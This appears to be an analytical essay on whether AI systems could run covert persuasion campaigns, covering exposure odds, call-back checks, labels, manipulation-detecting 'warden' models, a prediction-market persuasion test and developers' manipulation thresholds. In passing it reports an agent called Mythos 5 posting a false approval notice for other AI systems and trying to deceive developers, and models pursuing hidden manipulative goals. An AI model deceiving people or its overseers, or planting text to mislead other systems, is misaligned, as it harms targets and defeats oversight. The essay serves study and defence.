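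A low ceiling would also be only partly reassuring, because AI systems could still gain influence through quantity. Wiblin suggested to Caplan that machines only as capable as smart humans could still outnumber them, because software is quick to copy. Caplan was not worried as long as people had programmed the machines to serve human ends, so his confidence did not depend only on persuasion being weak. McKenna doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people, but worries that a few companies or governments could produce so many arguments that they dominate public debate, even if each argument is no better than one a person could write.

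## Would checking, suspicion and opposition defeat a campaign?

Checking, suspicion and opposition would probably defeat most careless campaigns. A careful one is much harder to stop unless the target has some source of information that the persuader does not control. Many of the obstacles have little to do with how persuasive the campaign is. For example, a clerk in the minister's office may look up the policy institute's address, the adviser may hear about the campaign and argue against it, or the hired researcher may ring on the wrong day.

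### Copies and their fingerprints

The LessWrong writer who ranked levels of persuasion also gave a general reason to expect fakes to fail. An object needs only a few properties to do its job, but an inspector could measure a vast number of others, which the writer calls a fingerprint. Copying what an object does is therefore much easier than making a copy that nobody can tell from the original. For example, anyone can print money for a board game, but forging real banknotes is very hard. The inspector can also keep looking. Someone who suspects that a petrol car is really electric can drive it, open the bonnet, take it apart or ring the manufacturer.

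The invented policy institute needs only a report and a website to impress the minister. A real institute also has a lease, tax records, former employees and perhaps a past dispute with its landlord. A persuader could fake any of these, but would have to guess which ones somebody will ask about.

One reply is that most people check very little. Suppose the institute has 100 checkable details, and the persuader has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. An investigator who checks all 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A busy official who checks five has about a 5 per cent chance. Even then, a mistake may not prove the institute is fake, since real institutes also have wrong addresses on their websites.

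Most volunteers in the romance experiment could recognise their AI partner's fingerprint, but only after learning that it had one. A persuader who can choose whom to approach will look for people who do not check. Even a persuader who needs to persuade a particular minister may be able to choose which of the minister's staff sees the report first.

The signs that a model wrote a text can also become harder to spot. When a blogger asked readers to tell his own writing from a model's imitations, most of them could not, although one critic thought the right answers were obvious and expected readers to improve as they saw more AI text. But developers could also use tests that catch imitations to improve them, for example by having a model that is good at recognising authors score imitations during training. They could do this only with tests they know about.

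### Long plans and repeated attempts

A campaign with many steps has many chances to go wrong. If it needs twelve steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of success, all twelve succeed only 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹²).

That figure assumes that one failure ruins the plan. If the persuader can retry every failed step once, the chance of success rises to 97 per cent. If it can retry only half of its failures, the chance is 73 per cent. Some steps are easy to repeat, such as ringing an office where nobody answered. The figure also assumes that the steps are independent. If they all depend on the same guess about the minister's character, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance for the whole plan could then be close to 95 per cent.

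Repeated attempts help a persuader who can move on to someone else. If the persuader approaches twenty people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being persuaded, the chance of persuading at least one is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). That chance is lower if the people tend to react alike, and it stays at 5 per cent if all twenty would react in the same way.

Failed attempts may also be dangerous. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a 10 per cent chance of an exposure that ends the campaign, and an 85 per cent chance of coming to nothing. A persuader who approaches people one at a time, and stops after the first success, succeeds within twenty attempts about 32 per cent of the time:

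0.05 × (1 − 0.85²⁰) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.32

More attempts would hardly help. Each attempt is half as likely to succeed as to be exposed, so the chance of succeeding before being exposed cannot exceed one in three.

| Chance of exposure per attempt | Success within 20 attempts | Limit with endless attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 83% |
| 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% | 14% |

The chance of exposure therefore matters more than the number of attempts, which weakens the argument that AI systems will succeed because they can easily make many attempts. A suspicious target, a routine check or a helper who talks might expose a campaign.

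The harm from an exposure also depends on how many successes it undoes. If the persuader approaches all twenty people at once and a single exposure undoes every success, it has only an 8 per cent chance of keeping any (0.9²⁰ − 0.85²⁰). But if its personas have no visible connection, losing one may do little harm to the campaign. Spam filters caught most of the Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts without exposing the experiment.

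### Call-backs and second signatures

Companies have long faced fraudsters who impersonate a boss or supplier by email to obtain a payment. A common defence is to require an employee to ring the supposed sender on a number the company already has, and a second employee to approve the payment. This rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious, because an employee who follows it will make the call however convincing the email is.

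*From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026), an article by the Association for Financial Professionals, describes someone who received an urgent and very convincing payment request that appeared to come from their boss, who was sitting next to them at the time. The quality of the forgery made no difference because the recipient could check with the boss directly.

It is hard to say how often call-backs work. In AFP's survey, summarised in *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), 76 per cent of American organisations had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) reports that email impersonation reached 74 per cent of organisations, up from 63 per cent in 2024. These figures show that attempts are common but not how many succeeded, because a company that stopped every attempt would still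 count as having faced fraud.

A call-back is also less useful to the minister than to a company. It can show who sent a message, but the freelance researcher is a real person who would gladly confirm having called. If the persuader has paid real constituents to write, they will confirm their letters too. A call-back also cannot show whether the adviser is disloyal.

A second official helps only if they check for fakes independently. If each official misses one fake in five, both will miss one in 25. But if the second relies on the first one's notes, they will still miss one in five.

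### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI.

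Labels are no more effective on written messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. It made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were whether the researchers said that an AI or a human expert had written them, or did not mention an author.

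Telling people about the persuader's purpose works much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, and the shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a similar reduction with a short general warning that people can prompt a model to persuade and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political opinions by 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

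Warnings may help less when people depend on the AI for their options as well as for advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, after the researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books for promotion. When an ordinary search engine ranked those books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike someone arguing about politics, a person browsing unfamiliar books may have no existing opinion to weigh against the chatbot's recommendation.

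Fakes can also do damage after people learn that they are fake. According to *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), fake videos influenced even viewers who believed a warning and knew that the video was fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a separate study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the reputations of politicians shown in such videos. Likewise, the minister might still suspect the adviser after learning that the letters were fakes.

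The two warning experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they cannot show whether the protection lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it may weaken as people get used to such notices. They also point out that a notice of purpose depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot chooses to report. A law-abiding company might explain what its chatbot is for, but a secret campaign would carry no notice.

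### Training people to resist

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial meant to help people resist persuasion. In the tutorial, LLMimic, people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They pick likely next words, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that earn a higher score. The examples include stereotypes, manipulative language and emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

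The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving any particular cause, or recommended hotels. The odds of persuasion were 42 per cent lower for people who had taken the tutorial. If half of an untrained group would be persuaded, for example, about 37 per cent of a trained group would be. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anything from 4 to 65 per cent. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary.

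The tutorial made both the charity request and the dubious one less successful, so it may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general without improving their judgment. A minister who discounted every accusation would be harder to deceive, but would also ignore honest evidence that an adviser was disloyal.

Fan and colleagues could not establish why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those ratings did not predict who would resist. They tested resistance in the same session and call for longer studies, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. The participants also knew they were practising on a machine, whereas the minister would be dealing with letters, a report and a human voice on the telephone.

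### AI assistants as a defence

An AI assistant can warn people while they are being manipulated. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, each after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served it 65.4 per cent of the time. For some participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected manipulation. With a warden, the rate fell to 30.4 per cent.

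The warden was a weaker model than the adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with models in place of the human participants. Without a warden, dishonest advisers succeeded in 34.7 per cent of these simulations, compared with 13.5 per cent with a weak warden and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the adviser. Spotting manipulation in a conversation may therefore take less ability than carrying it out, which is encouraging for anyone who has to defend against a more capable system.

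The warden's main drawback is false alarms. It also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the decision an honest adviser was helping them towards. The drop for dishonest advisers was 35 points, but honest advisers may be much more common. If one adviser in a hundred were dishonest, the warden would prevent about 35 bad outcomes and 851 good ones over 10,000 decisions. The numbers would be equal only if about one adviser in five were dishonest. The warden could still be worth having if one successful deception did more harm than many false alarms. Some false alarms also did little damage, because people who hesitated to give an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead.

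*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of delivering such warnings, using a tool that checked for tactics such as flattery and favouritism towards a brand. Immediate alerts reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Neither briefing people beforehand nor alerts that required a written response had a significant effect. With 150 people in five groups, the study was too small to show reliably which version is best. Four-fifths of participants never marked any message as manipulative, so the alerts seem to have changed what people did without making them much better at recognising manipulation.

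An AI assistant cannot help people who ignore it, and *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), which tested AI help against scam messages, found that the most vulnerable users were often the least receptive to that help.

These experiments all tested assistants on conversations or messages, not on a whole staged campaign, much of which happens elsewhere. A useful assistant for the minister would check who founded the institute and when each of the five sources first appeared. An AI could check all 100 details in the time a busy official took to check five. If such checks become quick and easy, defenders may gain more from AI than forgers do, because a forger has to get right every detail that somebody might examine.

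### When the persuader controls the check

A check is useful only if its result depends on the truth. If the minister looks up the institute and finds the website that the persuader built, the site will look genuine whether or not the institute is. The search should therefore leave the minister's opinion unchanged, but it will probably feel like confirmation, in which case the minister would have been better off not checking.

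The Arup employee's suspicion failed in much this way, because the video call that settled it was no more independent than the email.

In the shopping experiment, the chatbot was both the adviser and the main source of information about the books. When Salvi and colleagues told it to hide its intentions, only 14.6 per cent of people reported noticing any bias, while 40.7 per cent chose a promoted book. The chatbot was much less persuasive than when it promoted the books openly. But about 20 per cent of people would have chosen a promoted book by chance, so hidden promotion still had about half the effect of open promotion.

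An AI assistant does not solve this problem if it finds the same planted documents on the web. A persuader might also try to deceive the assistant directly. The Mythos 5 agent did something like this when it posted a false notice of approval for other AI systems to read. And if the persuader is itself the minister's assistant, it can simply repeat its story when the minister asks it to check.

Checks are most useful when the persuader can neither prepare for them nor block them. The minister could ask the adviser in person, or ring an old colleague whose number is in a paper address book. A campaign can plan for the obvious checks, but it cannot easily plan for everyone the minister might happen to talk to. The stranger who exposed the Mythos 5 agent ran the code, so it did not matter how many personas had vouched for it.

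### Rivals with equal systems

Opposing campaigns may largely cancel out if both sides have equally good AI systems, much as good lawyers on both sides of a case do. But a court ensures that each side sees the evidence and can reply. Outside court, campaigns can cancel out only if both sides know there is a dispute, can reach the same person and have comparable resources. McKenna's concern about a few powerful actors is partly that resources will be unequal, because only those who can afford to create persuasive AI can easily use it on a large scale.

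If two rival AI systems are equally skilled, truth should give the honest side an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than in a contest between humans. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when they argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the rates were 59 and 34 per cent. Arguing for the right answer raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for AI and 25 for humans. These rates are for persuaders arguing one side, so a direct contest between two AI systems could turn out differently.

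Secrecy can prevent the adviser from replying in time. Even an adviser with an excellent AI system cannot answer letters that nobody has mentioned. By the time the adviser learns of them, the minister may already have sacked the adviser, who will not automatically get the job back even if the effect of a single conversation fades within months. A persuader who reaches the minister first can also discredit the reply in advance. If the persuader predicts that the adviser will call the letters forgeries, a truthful denial can look like further evidence of guilt.

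Opposition also does little for someone it cannot reach, such as Nelson Hart once the officers had sidelined his wife.

A persuader can also work on the people around the target. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers followed the group. When one other person gave the right answer, these errors fell by about three-quarters. If everyone else in the office already believes that the adviser is disloyal, the minister may find it hard to disagree, but one colleague who defends the adviser might make a great difference. An opponent may therefore not need to match the whole campaign if it can make sure that someone near the target still judges independently and speaks up.

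Equal systems may also be less independent than they look. One forum commenter imagines the leaders of the United States, Britain, China and the European Union all taking advice from the same few "scheming viziers" on loan from three firms. If the minister, the adviser and the opposition all use copies of one model, a bias in that model would affect all of them, and none could use their copy to correct the others.

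An evenly matched contest can still favor one side. Suppose the adviser's allies answer every accusation with equally impressive evidence of loyalty, and the minister can no longer tell which documents are real. The minister may then decide to trust nobody. The adviser needs the minister's confidence to do the job, so a persuader who only wanted to destroy that confidence would have succeeded even if the minister never believed the accusations.

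## What would count as evidence?

No public experiment has tested whether an AI system with money, accounts and helpers could persuade people determined to refuse it. The closest thing to such a test used human persuaders and began as a joke. In 2025 Manifold, a play-money prediction market, asked Yudkowsky how anyone could measure superhuman persuasion. He suggested a market that one person would have to resolve "NO" unless an AI persuaded them to resolve it "YES".

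Users of a prediction market bet on a question, and the question's creator later decides who wins by declaring the answer. The creator normally reports an outside event, but in Yudkowsky's version the answer would depend only on whether the creator gave in to the persuader. The betting odds would therefore also show how likely bettors thought the persuader was to succeed.

### A month of lobbying

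Manifold's newsletter writer ran such a market in June 2025, but had the site's users do the persuading, to get a human result that an AI's could later be compared with. The writer promised to try hard to resolve NO and allowed any method except violence and other crimes.

A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many of them started lobbying the writer. They threatened bad ratings and offered play money and cat pictures, and one threatened to cut off his toes. A user called Tony was the most effective. He sent long daily messages, alternately aggressive and conciliatory, and used AI to write more of them and to search the writer's online history for personal details. When the two eventually met, Tony turned out to be pleasant and to have a side bet with his son about the result, which the writer found oddly moving. On the last day several users pledged large donations to charity, and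 the writer resolved the market YES. The writer later estimated that the chance of this had been about 20 per cent when the market opened.

The writer concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", because the harder one side pushed, the harder the users who had bet on NO pushed back. On this view, an AI that filled social media with mildly persuasive posts would soon provoke similar pushback from its opponents. The writer also thought that no simple benchmark could capture superhuman persuasion, because such persuasion is slow and complicated, and developers would quickly train their models to do well on the benchmark.

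One reader argued that if $4,000 can buy the result, the experiment shows the writer's price and little about persuasion. The writer thought about half the money would have gone to charity anyway, but had also told users that $10,000 in new donations would certainly be enough, so part of the month was haggling. The reader added that someone else might have held out and drawn the opposite conclusions, and also doubted the thermostat comparison, in which persuasion provokes pushback. Peer pressure works the other way, since each person who tells you to drink encourages the next, and most advertisements provoke no reaction at all. Pushback seems to need people who know about the persuasion and have something to lose by it. The market guaranteed both conditions, but a secret campaign would try to avoid them.

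The target also had little reason to hold out. Resolving YES had no downside for the writer except some guilt towards the people who had bet on NO, and the writer admits that being impossible to persuade would have made the experiment pointless. There was only one target, and by the usual 95 per cent standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 2.5 per cent.

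Still, the market had features that the typed experiments lacked. It lasted a month, the persuaders could choose their own methods, and the target had said no in advance.

### What a better test needs

A better test would need participants with a real reason to refuse, such as money they would lose by agreeing. It would also need a comparison group that nobody tries to persuade, because some people will usually do what the persuader wants without being asked.

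A test of persuasion needs a series of requests, from trivial to demanding, to show where each persuader stops succeeding. If the test uses only one request, and nearly everyone or nearly nobody agrees to it, the best persuader and a mediocre one will get about the same score. A series also shows how far the results are from supporting the claim that an AI could make anyone do anything.

The AI should compete against human teams with the same budget and the same number of weeks. The budget can pay for websites and helpers but not for bribes, which would bring back the problem of the $4,000. Researchers should also report the cost of each success. The newsletter writer suggested that an AI might deserve to be called superhuman if it could get the same result for $30 of computing and a piece of string sent by post. That is the right sort of comparison, but it would not be fair for the AI and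 the humans to try to persuade the same person, because the target would know what to expect the second time. Researchers would have to randomly assign different people to the AI and the humans.

The outcome should last, since most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. Targets must consent, but they shouldn't know when the attempt will come or what form it will take.

### An example with numbers

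Suppose researchers give 900 adults a secret word each, and promise £200 to everyone who has told nobody after six months. They recruit only people who think they have at most a 5 per cent chance of revealing the word, and who agree that somebody may try to deceive them during that time. The participants also play a weekly forecasting game with prizes, helped by an adviser who works for the study and is usually right.

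| Request | What the target loses by agreeing |
|---|---|
| Take a call from a stranger | Ten minutes |
| Sign a statement they had earlier said they opposed | Some pride |
| Reveal the secret word | £200 |
| Dismiss the adviser | Good advice, and probably some prizes |

The last request is a harmless version of the minister's case. The main measure is whether someone reveals the secret word, because that result is unambiguous.

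The researchers assign 200 people to an AI agent that can act freely, 200 to the same agent limited to messages, and 400 to human teams. Nobody approaches the remaining 100. Comparing the two AI groups shows how much free action adds. Each campaign lasts six weeks, starts on a date hidden from the target, and has a budget of up to £1,000 per target, including wages or computing.

The group size of 200 comes from a standard formula. If the two true success rates are *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each group is about

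7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The multiplier 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that isn't there. For rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 per group.

| Success rates to tell apart | Targets needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
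| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The last row is discouraging, because success will be rarest for the most serious requests, and those are the ones people worry about most.

The human group needs more targets because teams differ in ability, and a test with a single team would measure only that team. Suppose there are 20 teams with 20 targets each, and differences between teams account for 5 per cent of the variation in results. The usual correction multiplies the required number of targets by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which raises it from about 200 to about 390.

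This compares the AI with the average team. To compare it with the best team, the researchers would have to retest the first-round winner on new people, because its score will have been partly luck. If all 20 teams had a true success rate of 20 per cent, the top scorer would still typically persuade seven or eight of its 20 targets.

An AI could persuade fewer people than human teams do but spend less on each success. Suppose the teams spend the full £1,000 per target and succeed with 20 per cent, while the AI spends £200 and succeeds with 10 per cent. Each success then costs the teams £5,000 and the AI £2,000. This would not yet show superhuman persuasion if the standard is the best human team with the same resources. To meet that standard, the AI would have to succeed with more than 20 per cent of targets when it also spent £1,000 on each.

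Three months later, before revealing the deception, the researchers would ask everyone who had dismissed the adviser whether they wanted the adviser back. Throughout the study, participants could also press a button whenever they suspected they were being approached. Button presses by the 100 people whom nobody approached would show how often ordinary messages arouse suspicion.

The bonuses and campaigns would cost up to £980,000. But £1,000 per target is far less than the $413,268 that Canadian police spent on Nelson Hart, so even this test might not show what a very expensive campaign could do.

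### Why the test would be hard to run

Participants would have to consent, and people who know that a deception is coming will be suspicious of any odd message for six months. The test would therefore probably underestimate how well the same campaign works on someone who expects nothing. Volunteers may also differ from other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes this point about its own participants, who had chosen to take part, many of them several times. A campaign also reaches people who have not consented, such as the target's husband or colleagues, and an ethics committee would probably put them off limits. The persuaders would then lose much of their freedom to act.

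Researchers also can't cause real harm, so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the largest set of manipulation tests so far, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had the model promote investment funds and food supplements that did not exist. In the policy task, the model argued for or against a public policy, and participants could then donate to an invented non-profit group that shared their final view. At the end, the researchers told participants the truth in a video, followed by a compulsory quiz. To keep participants from discovering earlier that the groups didn't exist, the researchers did not let them leave the browser window. This precaution was sensible in a study of conversation, but it removed the outside checks that a staged campaign has to survive, so the same method could not test such a campaign.

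King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind, where the work took place, is exploring how to run tests ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs. The company also plans to study how models' ability to act as agents affects manipulation.

Testing on simulated people would solve the ethical problem, and a program can easily produce thousands of them. But Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. If a simulation changes what the persuader does, it is a poor guide to whether the persuader would succeed with real people.

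Safety training also makes persuasive ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses to persuade may still be able to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things like radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This measures willingness, so it doesn't show that Gemini is the better persuader. Measuring ability requires a version of the model without that training, which usually only the developer can provide. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without its cyber filters for the same reason. The agent's attempt to deceive two real developers shows the danger of running such tests on the open internet.

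The newsletter writer's worry about benchmarks is more serious here than in most fields, because a test that accurately scores thousands of persuasion attempts could also be used to train a model to persuade. The organisers would have to keep the detailed results private and change the requests each time.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI used to grade its models on persuasion, and it rated GPT-4o "medium". *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* notes that this single label covered mixed results for different media. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, outsiders lost a published level to compare later models' results against.

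Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later, and the threshold remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

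The threshold's reference to interactions with the model matters for free action, because the minister might never exchange a word with the system that arranged the letters, the report and the telephone call. The threshold also comes under misuse by people, so it poorly fits an agent that starts deceiving someone on its own initiative. The framework deals separately with models that might escape human control.

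Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold. It reasons that the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so stricter measures would hold back innovation too much to be justified. That may be right for mass propaganda, but it is less convincing for a campaign against one official, who may act before anyone notices the campaign.

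The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model gets that far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the others read flashcards that argued for one side. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor. The results were far below the alert threshold, but the report does not give a number for that threshold, so readers can't calculate the gap.

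Flashcards are also a weak baseline. Beating them shows that a conversation with the model has some effect, but not whether a skilled person would have done better, so the test cannot detect superhuman persuasion in any of its three meanings.

Akbulut and colleagues extended the same method to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro did best in an investment task and worst when recommending supplements. In the supplement task, a model given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate was less likely than the flashcards to strengthen people's existing preference. The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made the model dull and repetitive, though the flashcards for that task were also unusually persuasive.

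The researchers also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. The model used them in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. But people in the two groups changed their minds about equally often, and those who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded. Counting tactics therefore can't replace measuring results, although it is much cheaper. Results also differed enough between India and the other two countries that a test in one place may not predict effects elsewhere.

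Other developers are starting to test for this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. Each company decides what to test and what result would be worrying. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes some of the latest changes but says the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

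### The European rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. A model safety framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the four main risks. OpenAI has signed the code, so it is still committed to assessing the risk of manipulation in Europe, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

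The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence both large populations and individuals who make high-stakes decisions. This fits the minister's case better than Google DeepMind's threshold does. But the code sets no success rate at which a model becomes too persuasive. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and have to justify them.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which is binding, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that no ethical experiment can cause such harm, so they measure small changes in belief and small payments instead. A regulator using these results has to judge how someone who gave up part of a $3 bonus would behave when much more was at stake.

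### What should change each side's mind

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI free to act can out-persuade the best human teams, and a believer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. Both agree that the test described above has a 60 per cent chance of showing a clear win for the AI if the claim is true, and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. These figures are invented, but given them, Bayes' rule determines how much each person should revise their estimate after seeing the result.

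| | Before the test | After a clear AI win | After no clear win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 57% | 4% |
| Believer | 80% | 98% | 63% |

A win for the AI should change the sceptic's view a great deal. The lack of a win should change the believer's view much less, because a test with wary volunteers, small budgets and mild requests could easily miss a real ability. If both had agreed beforehand that the test would detect a true advantage nine times in ten, the same result would lower the believer's confidence to 30 per cent. Believers should therefore say in advance which test they would trust, so that they can't explain away any failure by saying that the AI needed more time, more money or fewer rules.

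A sceptic should be impressed if an AI beats several well-funded human teams at getting the secret word, and a second group of researchers with no commercial interest gets the same result. If each generation of models did better than the last on the same test, that would also count against a low ceiling on persuasive skill, particularly if the gains continued after the AI had passed the best team. Outside the laboratory, the most telling evidence would be full records of a campaign that an AI ran without human planning, in which it deceived a careful target for months even though the target had independent people to ask.

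Anyone who believes that a free-acting AI could out-persuade every human should lose confidence if the agent with £1,000 and freedom to act does no better than the same agent limited to messages. That would suggest that websites and helpers add little, or that AI systems use them badly. If models became much more capable without becoming more persuasive, that would suggest a ceiling on persuasion. It would also count against the belief if people who followed a simple habit, such as ringing one trusted person before acting, were no more likely to do what the AI wanted than people nobody had approached.

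The absence of known cases is harder to interpret, because a successful deception may never be discovered. It is stronger evidence when someone has searched where a campaign would have left traces, such as the complete records of the agents a company runs. If several developers let outsiders search such records for years, and the outsiders found only clumsy, short-lived attempts, people who believe AI systems can persuade better than any human would have to conclude that the systems either rarely try or are not very good at it.

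Some evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. Another study in which an AI persuades paid strangers in a 15-minute chat would only confirm what both sides can already accept. A model's refusal to persuade someone shows what it will do, but it may be able to do much more. If one person gives in after a month, whether to an AI or to a crowd, that shows only that this person can be persuaded.
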